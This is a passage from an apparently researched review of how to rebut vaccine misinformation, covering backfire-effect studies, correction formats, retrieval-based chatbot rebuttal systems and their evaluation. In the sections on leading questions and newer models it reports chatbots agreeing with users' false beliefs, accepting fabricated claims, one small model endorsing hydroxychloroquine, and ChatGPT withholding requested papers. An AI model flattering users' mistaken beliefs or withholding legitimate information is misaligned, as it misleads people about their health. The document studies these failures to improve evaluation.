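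The early evidence looked worrying, particularly for vaccines. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes the best-known case, in which Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz gave people a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside facts. Half an hour later, readers remembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen the flyer. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* summarises another experiment, in which Nyhan and colleagues showed parents a text correcting the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Belief in the claim fell, but the parents least favourable to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate. In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Pluviano and colleagues (2017) tested a myths-and-facts sheet, among other materials, on 120 people in Italy and Britain. A week later, those who had read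 the sheet believed more strongly than a control group that vaccines cause side effects and autism.

Such findings led researchers to advise campaigners not to repeat myths, but the evidence for this advice was thin. Skurnik and colleagues never published their study, so others cannot examine it properly. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, add that many other supposed cases showed only that the correction's effect wore off and belief returned to its starting level.

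Ecker and colleagues also repeated the 2017 experiment with the same materials and a larger sample of 380 people in Britain. They measured each belief with seven questions instead of one, and added a group that saw ten myths labelled as myths with no explanation. If familiarity causes a backfire, this group should have shown one. On average, no group held the beliefs more strongly than the control group, either immediately or a week later. This was also true of parents and of the third of participants with the most negative views of vaccines. Straight after reading, people who saw myths with facts worried less about side effects and believed less in the autism link than the control group, but their willingness to vaccinate did not change measurably.

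The experiment also shows how easily someone could mistake random variation for a backfire effect. In the control group, which read unrelated healthcare advice, 20% scored higher on vaccine misconceptions immediately afterwards than they had at the start, compared with 5% of those who read the myths with facts. Some readers of any rebuttal will report a stronger false belief afterwards, and a developer without a control group cannot tell whether the rebuttal caused it.

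Larger studies have had similar results. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) describes five experiments in which Wood and Porter tested 52 corrections on 10,100 people and found no backfire. *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* argues that later research and press coverage exaggerated the original finding, and that misperceptions last mainly because the effects of corrections fade or politicians and the media drown them out. These findings don't rule out backfire. Ecker and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have missed small effects, and researchers have reported a backfire from messages aimed at pseudoscientific beliefs.

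A correction can succeed and still harm related beliefs. SciCommBites' *Myth‑Busting Misfire* summarises a 2023 experiment by Krause and colleagues on the myth that mRNA vaccines contain live viruses. Correcting the myth lowered trust in vaccines that do contain live viruses, presumably because the denial made a live virus sound like something to fear. The effect was stronger among people less accepting of vaccines. Adding a message about live-virus vaccines reduced the harm without weakening the correction. A reply saying that the HPV vaccine is safe because it contains no live virus could cause the same problem. Tests of a rebuttal should therefore measure related beliefs as well as the one it targets.

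### Putting the myth or the fact first

If repeating a myth is usually safe, a writer still has to decide where to put it. Morgan and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements in an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines. One of the myths was that the vaccine causes infertility, and Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025) gives the wording. The first version stated the myth and then the fact, that no evidence shows fertility problems in women or men. The second put the myth between two facts, which communicators call a fact sandwich, and the third gave only the facts. A control group got no message.

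Of the 892 participants, all US adults with concerns about vaccine safety, 361 had already had at least two doses, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests*. In this group, people who read the myth and then the fact had stronger intentions to get a booster than the control group. The other two arrangements made no clear difference. No message changed intentions among the 531 people with one dose or none, and none backfired in either group.

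This is weak evidence that the myth should come first. If the researchers split the vaccinated participants evenly, each arrangement had only about 90 of them, and the arrangement with a clear result did not necessarily work better than the two others with unclear results. The evidence against backfire is also weaker than it looks for people with one dose or none, who matter most. Of this group, 65% already had no intention of getting a dose in the next year, so their intentions could hardly fall further.

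*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on whether a correction should put the myth or the fact first, with subjects ranging from climate change to vaccines. In the first, 588 Americans read misleading claims about climate change and then a correction. Their average score for accurate beliefs, on a five-point scale, was 3.54 with the myth first, 3.64 with the fact first and 3.50 with facts alone, differences small enough to be chance. The myth-first group did worse on one question, estimating that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, against 88–89% in the other groups (the correct figure in the text was 97%). From all four experiments, the researchers concluded that order mattered little as long as the correction contained the key ingredients.

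A reply to the HPV post can reasonably start with the myth, because the reader has just seen it. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend stating the myth briefly and giving the correction more prominence.

### How much to explain

A good correction explains why the claim is false and what is true instead. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, researchers varied whether a correction referred directly to the false information and whether it offered another explanation of events. Either feature was enough to reduce people's reliance on the falsehood. A correction that only alluded to the false information and offered no alternative did no better than no correction. A reply that avoids mentioning the myth altogether could therefore be so indirect that readers don't connect it with what they believe.

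Other evidence on detail is less clear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful* reports that detailed corrections did better in the 2023 meta-analysis, but the experiments being compared differed in many other ways. Ecker and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, randomly assigning people to see the same ten myths with or without facts. Only the version with facts clearly beat the control materials immediately after reading. A week later, the two versions had similar results, and neither was clearly better than the control materials after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

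Schmid and Betsch's *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* combined the results of six experiments in which an audience heard someone deny the science. Leaving the denier unanswered harmed people's attitudes and intentions towards behaviour such as vaccination. Giving the facts and exposing the denier's rhetorical techniques each helped, but there was no evidence that complex combinations worked better. A reply to the HPV post could therefore explain what is wrong with DeLong's study or name the false equivalence behind the claim, without doing both at length.

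The explanation does not have to be a story either. *You don’t have to tell a story!* reports experiments comparing narrative corrections with plain ones, in which the narrative versions did not have the expected advantage. The researchers had submitted their plan for review before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

### Acknowledging the other side

A one-sided correction gives only the evidence for the true claim, which for the HPV post would be the Cochrane review. A two-sided correction first acknowledges the opposing concern and then answers it, so it would also address DeLong's study.

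Research on persuasion is mixed on whether to raise objections. In advertising, where people pay little attention, raising an objection can alert them to a product's weaknesses. Readers of health misinformation have already seen the objection, so mentioning it is less risky.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, tested both forms on 543 adults in China. Participants read the false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The researchers also varied whether the correction was attributed to the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission or an unspecified online source. Participants then rated their belief that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating more accurate belief.

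| Source named on the correction | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| National Health Commission | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unspecified online source | 5.26 | 5.59 |

Two-sided corrections scored 0.31 points higher on average. Dividing by the overall standard deviation of 1.24 gives a *d* of about 0.25, a small effect. The two-sided text also answered specific worries that the one-sided text didn't address, so the extra content may have helped as much as the balanced form. Every participant received a correction, and nobody measured their beliefs beforehand, so the experiment can show which correction scored higher but not whether either one changed participants' beliefs.

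### Naming a chatbot or a health authority

Corrections attributed to the health authority scored 0.41 points higher than those attributed to the chatbot (a *d* of about 0.33) and 0.31 points higher than those attributed to an unspecified source. Scores for the chatbot and the unspecified source did not differ clearly, so naming the chatbot had no detectable benefit, and there was little sign that it did harm.

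In the table, the two-sided message raised the chatbot's score by 0.47 points and the health authority's by only 0.15, but this difference was well within what chance could produce. Xu and colleagues do not claim that a chatbot gains most from a two-sided message.

Other experiments have found smaller or different effects of an AI label. Xu and colleagues describe one on raw milk in which corrections reduced false beliefs and risky intentions for at least a week, while the AI label generally had little effect. In an experiment by Sun and Pan, reported by Baydili and colleagues, 754 participants were more willing to share a correction presented as a fact-check, from either a person or an AI, than a simple rebuttal. Willingness to share is a different outcome from belief, so these results do not contradict the Chinese study.

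Xu and colleagues sensibly suggest that chatbots should anchor their corrections in official guidance, but they did not test this. They labelled the whole message as the authority's work, whereas a chatbot that cites an authority is still the source of its own message. The benefit probably also depends on trust in the authority. A parent who thinks that officials and drug companies work together may not welcome a correction with an official name on it.

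### Choices for a written rebuttal

In the table, "strong" means that several experiments or a meta-analysis support the choice, "moderate" that the evidence mostly agrees but has an important gap, and "weak" that only one or two experiments bear on it directly.

| Choice | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the claim instead of ignoring it | Strong for belief | Publication bias may inflate the effect, and changes in belief may not carry over to behaviour. |
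| State the false claim once and say clearly that it is false | Strong that this rarely backfires | Small backfires, or backfires in unusual groups, could escape notice. |
| Explain the error and give the true account | Moderate | In the vaccine experiment, the advantage over a bare label was gone after a week. |
| Choose the order that reads best | Moderate | The results for single questions and subgroups conflict. |
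| Acknowledge the concern before answering it | Weak | The 2026 test covered one topic and had no uncorrected group. |
| Name the health authority behind the evidence | Weak | Nobody in that test saw a chatbot citing an authority. |
| Repeat the correction later | Moderate that the effect fades, weaker that repetition solves this | Few studies follow people for long. |

A reply to the HPV post that follows these choices might read: "The HPV vaccine does not leave girls unable to have children. A US study reported fewer pregnancies among vaccinated women, so it's understandable that people worry. But the journal retracted that study because of serious statistical flaws. The study also counted pregnancies, which depend partly on whether women want children yet. A 2025 Cochrane review found that the vaccine probably does not raise the risk of infertility." The reply leaves out the charge that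 the makers rushed the vaccine out for profit, which would need a separate answer if it troubles the reader.

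## Finding the evidence, writing the rebuttal and checking it

The sample reply to the HPV post depends on two facts the post leaves out: Cochrane's finding on infertility and the retraction of DeLong's study. Someone who knows the subject can recall both, but an automated system has to find them, fit them into a short reply and make sure the reply still matches the evidence. It can make mistakes at each step, and some of the checks researchers commonly use would miss the most serious mistakes.

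### From the post to a draft

The retrieval system that Anik and colleagues described in 2025 divides this work among five components, which they call agents. The components that write text all use the same small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different prompt for each job. They run in a fixed order:

1. The static retrieval agent searches a fixed library of documents from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It looks for passages that share keywords with the post and for passages with a similar meaning.
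2. The dynamic retrieval agent enters the post itself as a query in the search engine DuckDuckGo and extracts factual sentences from the results. A filter removes material that scores poorly for accuracy.
3. The summarisation agent ranks all the passages, keeps the best ten and condenses them. Its prompt tells the model to preserve key facts and drop anything redundant or speculative.
4. The counterspeech agent writes the reply. Its prompt asks for an empathetic opening, a simple correction, an example of why the claim is wrong, and two or three references to sources such as the WHO, the NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), all in under 120 words.
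5. The refinement agent rewrites the reply to make it clearer and more polite without changing the facts.

Some of these prompts leave out information that the model needs. The summarisation prompt contains the evidence but not the post, so the model has to select the important points without access to the claim that the reply will answer. In the HPV case, it might drop the retraction as a minor detail. The refinement prompt contains the post and the draft but not the evidence. It still instructs the model to ensure accuracy and to add trusted references if any are available, but the model can only add them from memory.

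Using the whole post as a search query is also risky because the results may include pages that repeat the claim in the same words. For the HPV post, two separate searches would be better, one for evidence on the infertility sub-claim and one for a retraction notice. The system also has no step that can reject a bad draft, so it always produces a reply.

### What each part adds

Anik and colleagues tested the system on Reddit posts about COVID-19, influenza and HIV. A classifier flagged 831 of the 1,161 posts they collected as misinformation. Human checkers agreed with it on 88% of a sample, so some of the flagged posts probably contained no misinformation. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the full system and for simpler versions. The guided prompt is the one described in step 4.

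| Version | Politeness | Relevance | Informativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no retrieval | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Guided prompt, no retrieval | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Guided prompt and library | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Guided prompt and web search | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Both searches, no summary or refinement | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Both searches and summary, no refinement | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
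| Full system | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The guided prompt made the largest difference, nearly doubling politeness without any retrieval. Adding only the library search or only the web search did not raise accuracy further. Combining both searches with a summary raised it from 0.83 to 0.87. Accuracy varied widely between replies, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 in most versions, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

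Removing the refinement step lowered politeness from 0.88 to 0.79 but raised informativeness from 0.78 to 0.82. The paper still describes the full system as the best on every measure. A developer who cares more about content than tone could leave this step out, or let it change only the opening sentence. Telling the model in the full system to reason step by step left accuracy about the same and lowered politeness to 0.74.

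Retrieval sometimes made replies worse. On HIV posts, adding the library to the guided prompt lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.68, although the full system reached 0.91. This may be because a small model handles long or loosely related passages poorly, and summarizing them makes them easier to use.

The full system helped only slightly on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, scoring 0.96 for accuracy compared with 0.94 for the guided prompt alone. The plain prompt appears to have scored much lower, at 0.81. But all four of its scores, and their standard deviations, are identical to those for the Reddit posts, which suggests a copying error.

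### Telling the model which concern to answer

Dhanuka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's replies by adding descriptions of the *CAVES* concern labels to the prompt, rather than by using retrieval. One tweet in their study, labelled "mandatory", objected to a nationwide vaccine. The model wrote a general defence of vaccine safety without the label, but when given the label it acknowledged personal choice and then argued that mandates protect the community.

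The second reply is more relevant, but it also takes a side in a political debate. Evidence of how well a vaccine works cannot settle whether a government should require it. A system that uses such labels needs an instruction to keep factual corrections separate from policy arguments.

Four people, two who described themselves as vaccine-hesitant and two as pro-vaccine, compared the two kinds of reply to 100 tweets. At least three of the four preferred the reply with labels for 48 tweets and the reply without labels for 27, and they split evenly on 26. These figures add up to 101, so at least one is wrong.

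The survey's design probably favoured the replies with labels, because raters saw the labels next to each tweet and one criterion was whether the reply covered all the key concerns. Someone reading the reply on social media would not see the labels. Even so, the replies with labels won only about 58% of the individual votes.

The raters tended to prefer the reply without labels when the labels did not fit the tweet's main point. This could be a problem for the HPV post, whose labels would cover side effects, drug company profits and claims of inadequate testing, but not infertility. The model might then give each of those three subjects a third of the reply. Adding the most important sub-claim to the prompt would be a simple way to prevent this.

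Real posts don't come with labels, so a working system has to predict them. Dhanuka and colleagues fine-tuned several models to do this, and the best, T5-Large, reached a macro-F1 of 0.882, compared with about 0.68 for two more conventional classifiers. This makes automatic labelling much more practical than it was in 2022, at least for tweets about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Drafting and correcting a reply to the HPV post

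Suppose that a system has retrieved the Cochrane review and the retraction notice, and writes this draft:

> It makes sense to worry about anything that might affect a girl's chances of having children. But the US study behind this claim was fraudulent, and the journal retracted it. A Cochrane review of 132 million people proved that the HPV vaccine does not cause infertility. The CDC agrees that the vaccine is safe.

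The draft is polite, relevant and right about the main point, but it contains several errors. A checker can find them by comparing each statement with the evidence.

| Statement in the draft | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "the US study behind this claim" | The post does not name its study, so the link to DeLong's paper is an inference. | Refer to "a 2018 US study". |
| "was fraudulent" | The retraction notice describes statistical flaws. | Say that the study had serious statistical flaws. |
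| "of 132 million people" | This is the total for the whole review, which covers many outcomes besides infertility. | Leave the number out. |
| "proved" | Cochrane rated the evidence on infertility as moderate certainty. | Say that the vaccine "probably does not raise the risk". |
| "The CDC agrees" | Neither retrieved document supports this. | Delete it, or retrieve and check the CDC's current advice. |

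The corrected reply could read:

> It makes sense to worry about anything that might affect a girl's chances of having children. A 2018 US study did link the HPV vaccine to fewer pregnancies, but the journal retracted it because of serious statistical flaws. The study also did not separate women who did not want children yet from any who could not have them. A 2025 Cochrane review found that the vaccine probably does not raise the risk of infertility. A doctor or nurse can go through the evidence with you.

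If the refinement step runs after this check, it could bring the errors back, for example by shortening "probably does not raise the risk" to "does not raise the risk". The system should therefore check the final version.

Checking a reply against retrieved documents shows whether the two match, but not whether the documents are reliable or whether the search missed something important. A reply based only on DeLong's paper could pass this check while spreading the false claim, so the system also has to check the sources themselves.

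### What similarity scores measure

Researchers often score a model's reply by how closely it resembles a reference reply. One common measure, BERTScore, converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It then matches each item in one text with the most similar item in the other. Precision is the average similarity for the items in the model's reply, and recall is the average for the items in the reference. The final score combines the two:

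F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Dhanuka and colleagues used this measure to compare four models with the two people who wrote replies to 40 tweets. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.8292 and a recall of 0.8524, which gives an F1 of 0.841. Tiny-Llama, a much smaller and weaker model, scored 0.840. All four models scored between 0.834 and 0.841.

These scores do not reflect a serious difference in quality. One tweet's author planned to rely on natural immunity and take hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that does not work against COVID-19. GPT-4o-mini replied that researchers had widely discredited the drug as a COVID-19 treatment. Tiny-Llama suggested that widespread use of the drug could help control the virus and save lives. Both replies discuss the same drug, virus and vaccine in similar language, so a score based on resemblance can rate them about equally even though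 one gives dangerous advice.

Similarity scores are also the main evidence for the five small models that Dhanuka and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's replies. The researchers compared the models' output with 990 replies that GPT-4o-mini had written with labels, partly using ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that two texts share. Gemma 2B's ROUGE-2 score rose from 15.7 when training and testing used no labels to 20.8 when both used them.

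Because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference replies, this result shows that the small model learned to imitate it, not that the small model's replies became more accurate or persuasive. If GPT-4o-mini made a mistake, a small model would score higher for repeating it. The improvement was also inconsistent, as Llama 3.2 1B's BERTScore was 0.877 without labels and 0.876 with them. Before using such a model, a developer would need people to check the facts in its replies, ideally replies to claims that were not in its training data.

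Other automatic scores have similar limits. Anik and colleagues measured relevance with BM25, a search-engine formula that gives a reply a higher score when it shares words with the post, especially rare ones. Repeating the myth can therefore raise a reply's score. They measured politeness with a classifier, which would rate a polite falsehood as highly as a polite correction.

### Using a language model as a judge

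A language model is a better judge than a word-matching formula because it can assess meaning. Anik and colleagues used one to rate replies for informativeness and accuracy, then had three people rate 100 of them. Agreement between the model and the people was at least 0.69 for accuracy and 0.65 for informativeness on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, the human raters initially disagreed with each other and settled on final ratings through discussion.

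The judge scored each reply's accuracy by comparing it with the evidence the system had gathered, so a true statement could lose points if the search had not found support for it. This may put replies written without retrieval at a disadvantage.

Dhanuka and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the same 100 pairs of replies that their human raters had compared, running it four times on each pair. It favoured the replies with labels 55.5% of the time and those without labels 24.5% of the time, with the rest tied. These totals resemble the human result, but the model and the people may still have disagreed about individual tweets. The four runs show only how consistent the model is, because they are not independent opinions.

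GPT-4o judged replies written by GPT-4o-mini, a model from the same family. Both replies in each pair came from GPT-4o-mini, so a bias towards that family's text would not explain the preference for labels. But the two models may share a bias towards longer or more thorough replies, and they may share factual errors, which the judge would then miss. Using a judge from a different developer, with access to the evidence, would reduce these risks, though people should still check a sample of its verdicts.

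### What readers and experts can judge

In the study by Anik and colleagues, ordinary readers preferred replies that had gone through the refinement step 72% of the time, even though the unrefined replies had scored higher with the model judge for informativeness. Readers chose the full system's reply as the most effective in 47% of cases, compared with 32% for the library version and 21% for the web version. The comparison left out the guided prompt without retrieval, so it does not show whether readers would have noticed any benefit from the searches.

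These preferences do not show whether a reply changes anyone's mind. The evaluators may never have believed the claims being rebutted, and a reply that seems effective to them might annoy someone who does. Two of the four raters in the tweet study were vaccine-hesitant, but two people cannot represent all vaccine-hesitant people.

Experts are better able to notice factual errors. In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* (Güvercin, Koçak and Aytekin, 2026), nine specialists in public health, paediatrics and infectious diseases rated ChatGPT-4o's answers to 20 common questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, the answers averaged 8.9 for scientific accuracy, 8.0 for correcting misinformation and 4.5 for citing sources. The answer on live vaccines during pregnancy had the lowest overall score, 7.2.

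The score for sources was low partly because the prompts contained only the question and did not ask for references. The experts' agreement on this criterion was also no better than chance (−0.005, where 0 means chance), so the average of 4.5 combines very different opinions of the same answers. Agreement on how well the answers corrected misinformation was also low, at 0.28. The experts had received written definitions but had not practised using them together. A team reviewing its own rebuttals could first have its experts score a few examples and discuss their differences.

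Experts can also misjudge how easy a text is for other people to read, perhaps because they already know the subject. In Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, two medical experts rated the chatbot answers as clear, with a median of at least 4 out of 5. But a standard readability formula placed nearly all the models' average scores at college level or above.

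### When the user insists that the myth is true

Someone who believes a myth may ask a leading question about it. Language models tend to agree with what the user already believes, which is called sycophancy, so a chatbot might go along with the mistake. It would then fail to correct the people a rebuttal is meant to reach.

Reis and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 vaccination myths from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. They presented each myth to each model in two ways. As a "curious skeptic", they asked whether the myth was true. As a "convinced believer", they stated that clear evidence and expert consensus supported it and asked the model to compile that evidence. Two medical experts both judged that all 66 replies refuted the myth.

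The believer's wording still lowered the quality of the replies. The share rated at least 4 for clarity fell from 97% to 70%, and all three models wrote text that was harder to read, even though believers most needed a clear explanation.

All five researchers worked for Pfizer, which makes vaccines and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The two medical experts did not know which model had written each reply, and the researchers published the ratings. Both steps make bias less likely but do not rule it out. The researchers report running the tests in July 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August, so either the date or the name of the model is probably wrong.

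A perfect score on 66 replies is also limited evidence that the model rarely fails. Only 33 of them answered the convinced believer. If the replies were independent, a model that failed 8% of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all 33 right. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 independent replies without a failure.

The myths were short and well known, and the researchers did not test longer conversations. Models have probably seen many corrections of such myths in training, but they do worse on claims that nobody has debunked before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a *Lancet* study from January 2026 in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims as true, and the worst accepted over half. Developers have since updated many of those models.

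Another audit found problems in about half of chatbots' answers. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation or bad advice, so the proportion may differ for everyday questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Their references were poor, with an average completeness score of 40%, and their answers nearly always sounded confident.

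There is less evidence on newer models. In October 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics published an informal test, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026). ChatGPT recommended vaccination and rejected a link between the vaccine and autism. When the testers asked what they could tell a doctor to support a decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind their concerns. It found a practice that accepted unvaccinated children, but added that the doctors there would not necessarily sign exemptions.

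ChatGPT gave a less helpful answer when the testers asked for key papers on the health risks of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. It wrote that it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but then listed no papers. This avoided spreading misinformation, but a suspicious parent might conclude that the chatbot was hiding something. If a user asks for studies linking the HPV vaccine to infertility, a better answer would name DeLong's paper and explain its retraction.

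The Pennsylvania test was small, and Ross does not describe repeated runs, so it shows what ChatGPT can do but not how often it does it. Developers should test their own systems with neutral questions, confident assertions, requests for one-sided evidence and invented claims. They should also include conversations in which the user keeps objecting, because a model that rejects a false claim in its first reply may accept it later.

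### When an official source changes

Most rebuttal systems treat health authorities as reliable. Anik and colleagues name the CDC as a trusted source in their prompts, and in their guidelines for labelling posts they define claims that contradict the CDC as misinformation. This approach became a problem in November 2025, when the CDC changed its page on autism and vaccines.

According to the new text, the statement that vaccines do not cause autism was not based on evidence, because studies had not excluded a causal role for the vaccines given to infants. Larson (2025), a scientist, quoted this reason in a complaint to the US health department. The old statement still remained on the page as a heading, which IFLScience links to a promise that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had made to Senator Bill Cassidy to win his vote. Cassidy criticised the new text, and KFF Health News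 reports that leading autism organisations condemned it.

The argument in the new text sets a standard that no vaccine could meet. A study can rule out effects above a certain size, but it can't prove that an effect is exactly zero. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, including a Danish study of more than 650,000 children described by Voices for Vaccines (2025). In a Canadian study described by Science Feedback, changing from one dose of MMR to two did not affect the rate of autism.

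An honest rebuttal should include the limits of this evidence. As Science Feedback notes, most of these studies compared children who had the MMR vaccine with children who did not, whatever other vaccines they had received. They provide stronger evidence about MMR than about all infant vaccines combined. But this gap in the research is not evidence of harm. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

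The altered page could mislead a retrieval system in several ways. Systems usually divide pages into short passages, so one search might return the heading and another the text that disputes it. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* reports that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a role, which a careless summary could present as evidence about what causes autism rather than what parents believe. Live web search normally keeps a system up to date, but here it would retrieve the new text, while an older library might still contain the previous version.

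Citing the CDC could also weaken a correct reply. A rebuttal might say that vaccines do not cause autism "according to the CDC", but a parent who followed the link would find that the agency disputes this. Citing the main studies and several independent bodies would make the reply more robust. The World Health Organization, for example, reviewed research published through 2025 and concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link.

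Removing the CDC from the list of trusted sources would discard much useful advice, such as the measles vaccination schedule that ChatGPT correctly cited in the Pennsylvania test. New evidence can also justify a change in an agency's advice. A system can keep dated copies of the pages it uses and alert a human reviewer when an important statement changes. The reviewer can then check whether the agency cited new research and whether other health authorities agree. The day after the CDC changed its page, CBS News found that other US health agency pages about autism and vaccines still had their old text, so even comparing pages within the government would have revealed the conflict.

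A chatbot that uses only official sources is especially vulnerable to this problem. The US government launched one, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot's developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), a doctor who works for CBS News asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and got both correct and incorrect answers. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, so a change to one of their pages could change its answers even if the underlying model stayed the same.

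The people who run a chatbot can also change what it will discuss. On its first day, the US government chatbot America.gov answered a question about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by citing official findings that contradicted President Trump. A day later it declined to answer the same question, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings, and the chatbot still contradicted Trump about inflation. A vaccine chatbot could stop correcting a myth just as suddenly. Developers can detect such changes by asking a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the answers with separately stored evidence.

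## Fitting the rebuttal to its reader

The corrected reply to the HPV post is accurate, but everyone who sees it gets the same text. A parent who finds reading hard may give up at "serious statistical flaws", and a reader who distrusts drug companies will find nothing in it about that concern. A language model can write a separate version for each of them at almost no extra cost. Researchers call this tailoring or personalisation, but they often use these words for several kinds of change, which require very different information about the reader.

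| What the reply is fitted to | What the system has to know | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stated concern | What the person wrote, or the answer to one question | Answering a worry the person does not have |
| Reading level or health literacy | How difficult a text the person can follow | Dropping an important qualification, or talking down to the reader |
| Identity (demographics, personality or values) | Age, sex, politics, personality scores or opinions | Writing to a stereotype, or to the wrong kind of person |

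### The reader's stated concern

A system can usually fit a reply to a person's concern without collecting personal data, because the person has already written the concern down. The system makes mistakes when it guesses which of a post's complaints matters to that person. A chatbot can ask before it answers, but a system replying publicly on social media has to rely on the text of the post.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested this approach on a political falsehood. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and asked each to describe one claim in their own words. A model then fact-checked that claim in a conversation with them. Participants became less confident in the claim than people who had an unrelated conversation or read a simple statement that the claim was wrong.

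The researchers tried two kinds of conversation, one that tailored the information and one that tailored the argument to the person's values. The results did not differ significantly. Both conversations addressed the participant's own claim, and appealing to values may add little once a reply does that. The experiment cannot show how much addressing that claim mattered, because no group received an equally long fact-check of a different claim.

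### Reading level and health literacy

Health literacy is the ability to understand, judge and use health information. *Speaking at the Right Level* describes Controlled-Literacy, a system that writes rebuttals for readers with low, medium or high health literacy. It measures how easy a text is to read with the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

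Short sentences and short words raise the score. The target is 80–100 for readers with low health literacy, 60–79 for medium and 0–59 for high. The corrected reply to the HPV post scores about 54, so the system would classify it as suitable only for readers with high health literacy.

Controlled-Literacy first chooses evidence at the reader's level, because a model given dense research papers tends to write dense replies. Its library covers COVID-19 and ranges from a children's activity book to research articles. The system searches by keyword and by meaning, then keeps only passages within the target range. It also discards any passage that a language model, playing a reader with the chosen level of literacy, rates below 3 out of 5.

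This filter could remove the best evidence. The journal's retraction notice and the technical text of the Cochrane review would probably be too difficult for the low-literacy range. Unless the library also included plain-language summaries of them, the parent who most needs a clear answer would get a reply based on weaker evidence. A safer design would choose evidence for its quality and then simplify it.

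The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Readability and reader preference each make up half of the score, or reward:

reward = 0.5 × readability reward + 0.5 × preference reward

readability reward = σ((*F* − *L*) ÷ *s*) − σ((*F* − *R*) ÷ *s*)

Here *F* is the reply's Flesch score, *L* and *R* are the lower and upper ends of the target range, and *s* controls how sharply the reward falls at the edges. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For low literacy, *L* is 80 and *R* is 100. If *s* were 2, a reply with a Flesch score of 90 would earn 0.99, one with 80 would earn 0.50 and one with 70 would earn 0.01. The reward therefore strongly favors reaching the range, but simplifying a reply that is already well inside it adds little.

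GPT-4o-mini supplies the preference reward. Prompted to respond as a reader with low, medium or high health literacy, it rates how clearly and effectively the reply corrects the claim. The model being trained writes four replies to each post. Group relative policy optimization then compares their rewards and trains the model to make those with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

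The researchers collected 440 Reddit posts containing COVID-19 misinformation and kept 88 of them for testing. The table shows averages over the three literacy levels. "Distance" is how many Flesch points the replies fell outside their target range, so lower is better.

| Model | Method | Politeness | Distance | Simulated preference | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 0.41 | 2.74 | 0.75 | 87% |
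| | Prompt and retrieval | 0.60 | 1.94 | 0.71 | 89% |
| | Controlled-Literacy | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompt only | 0.42 | 1.66 | 0.73 | 83% |
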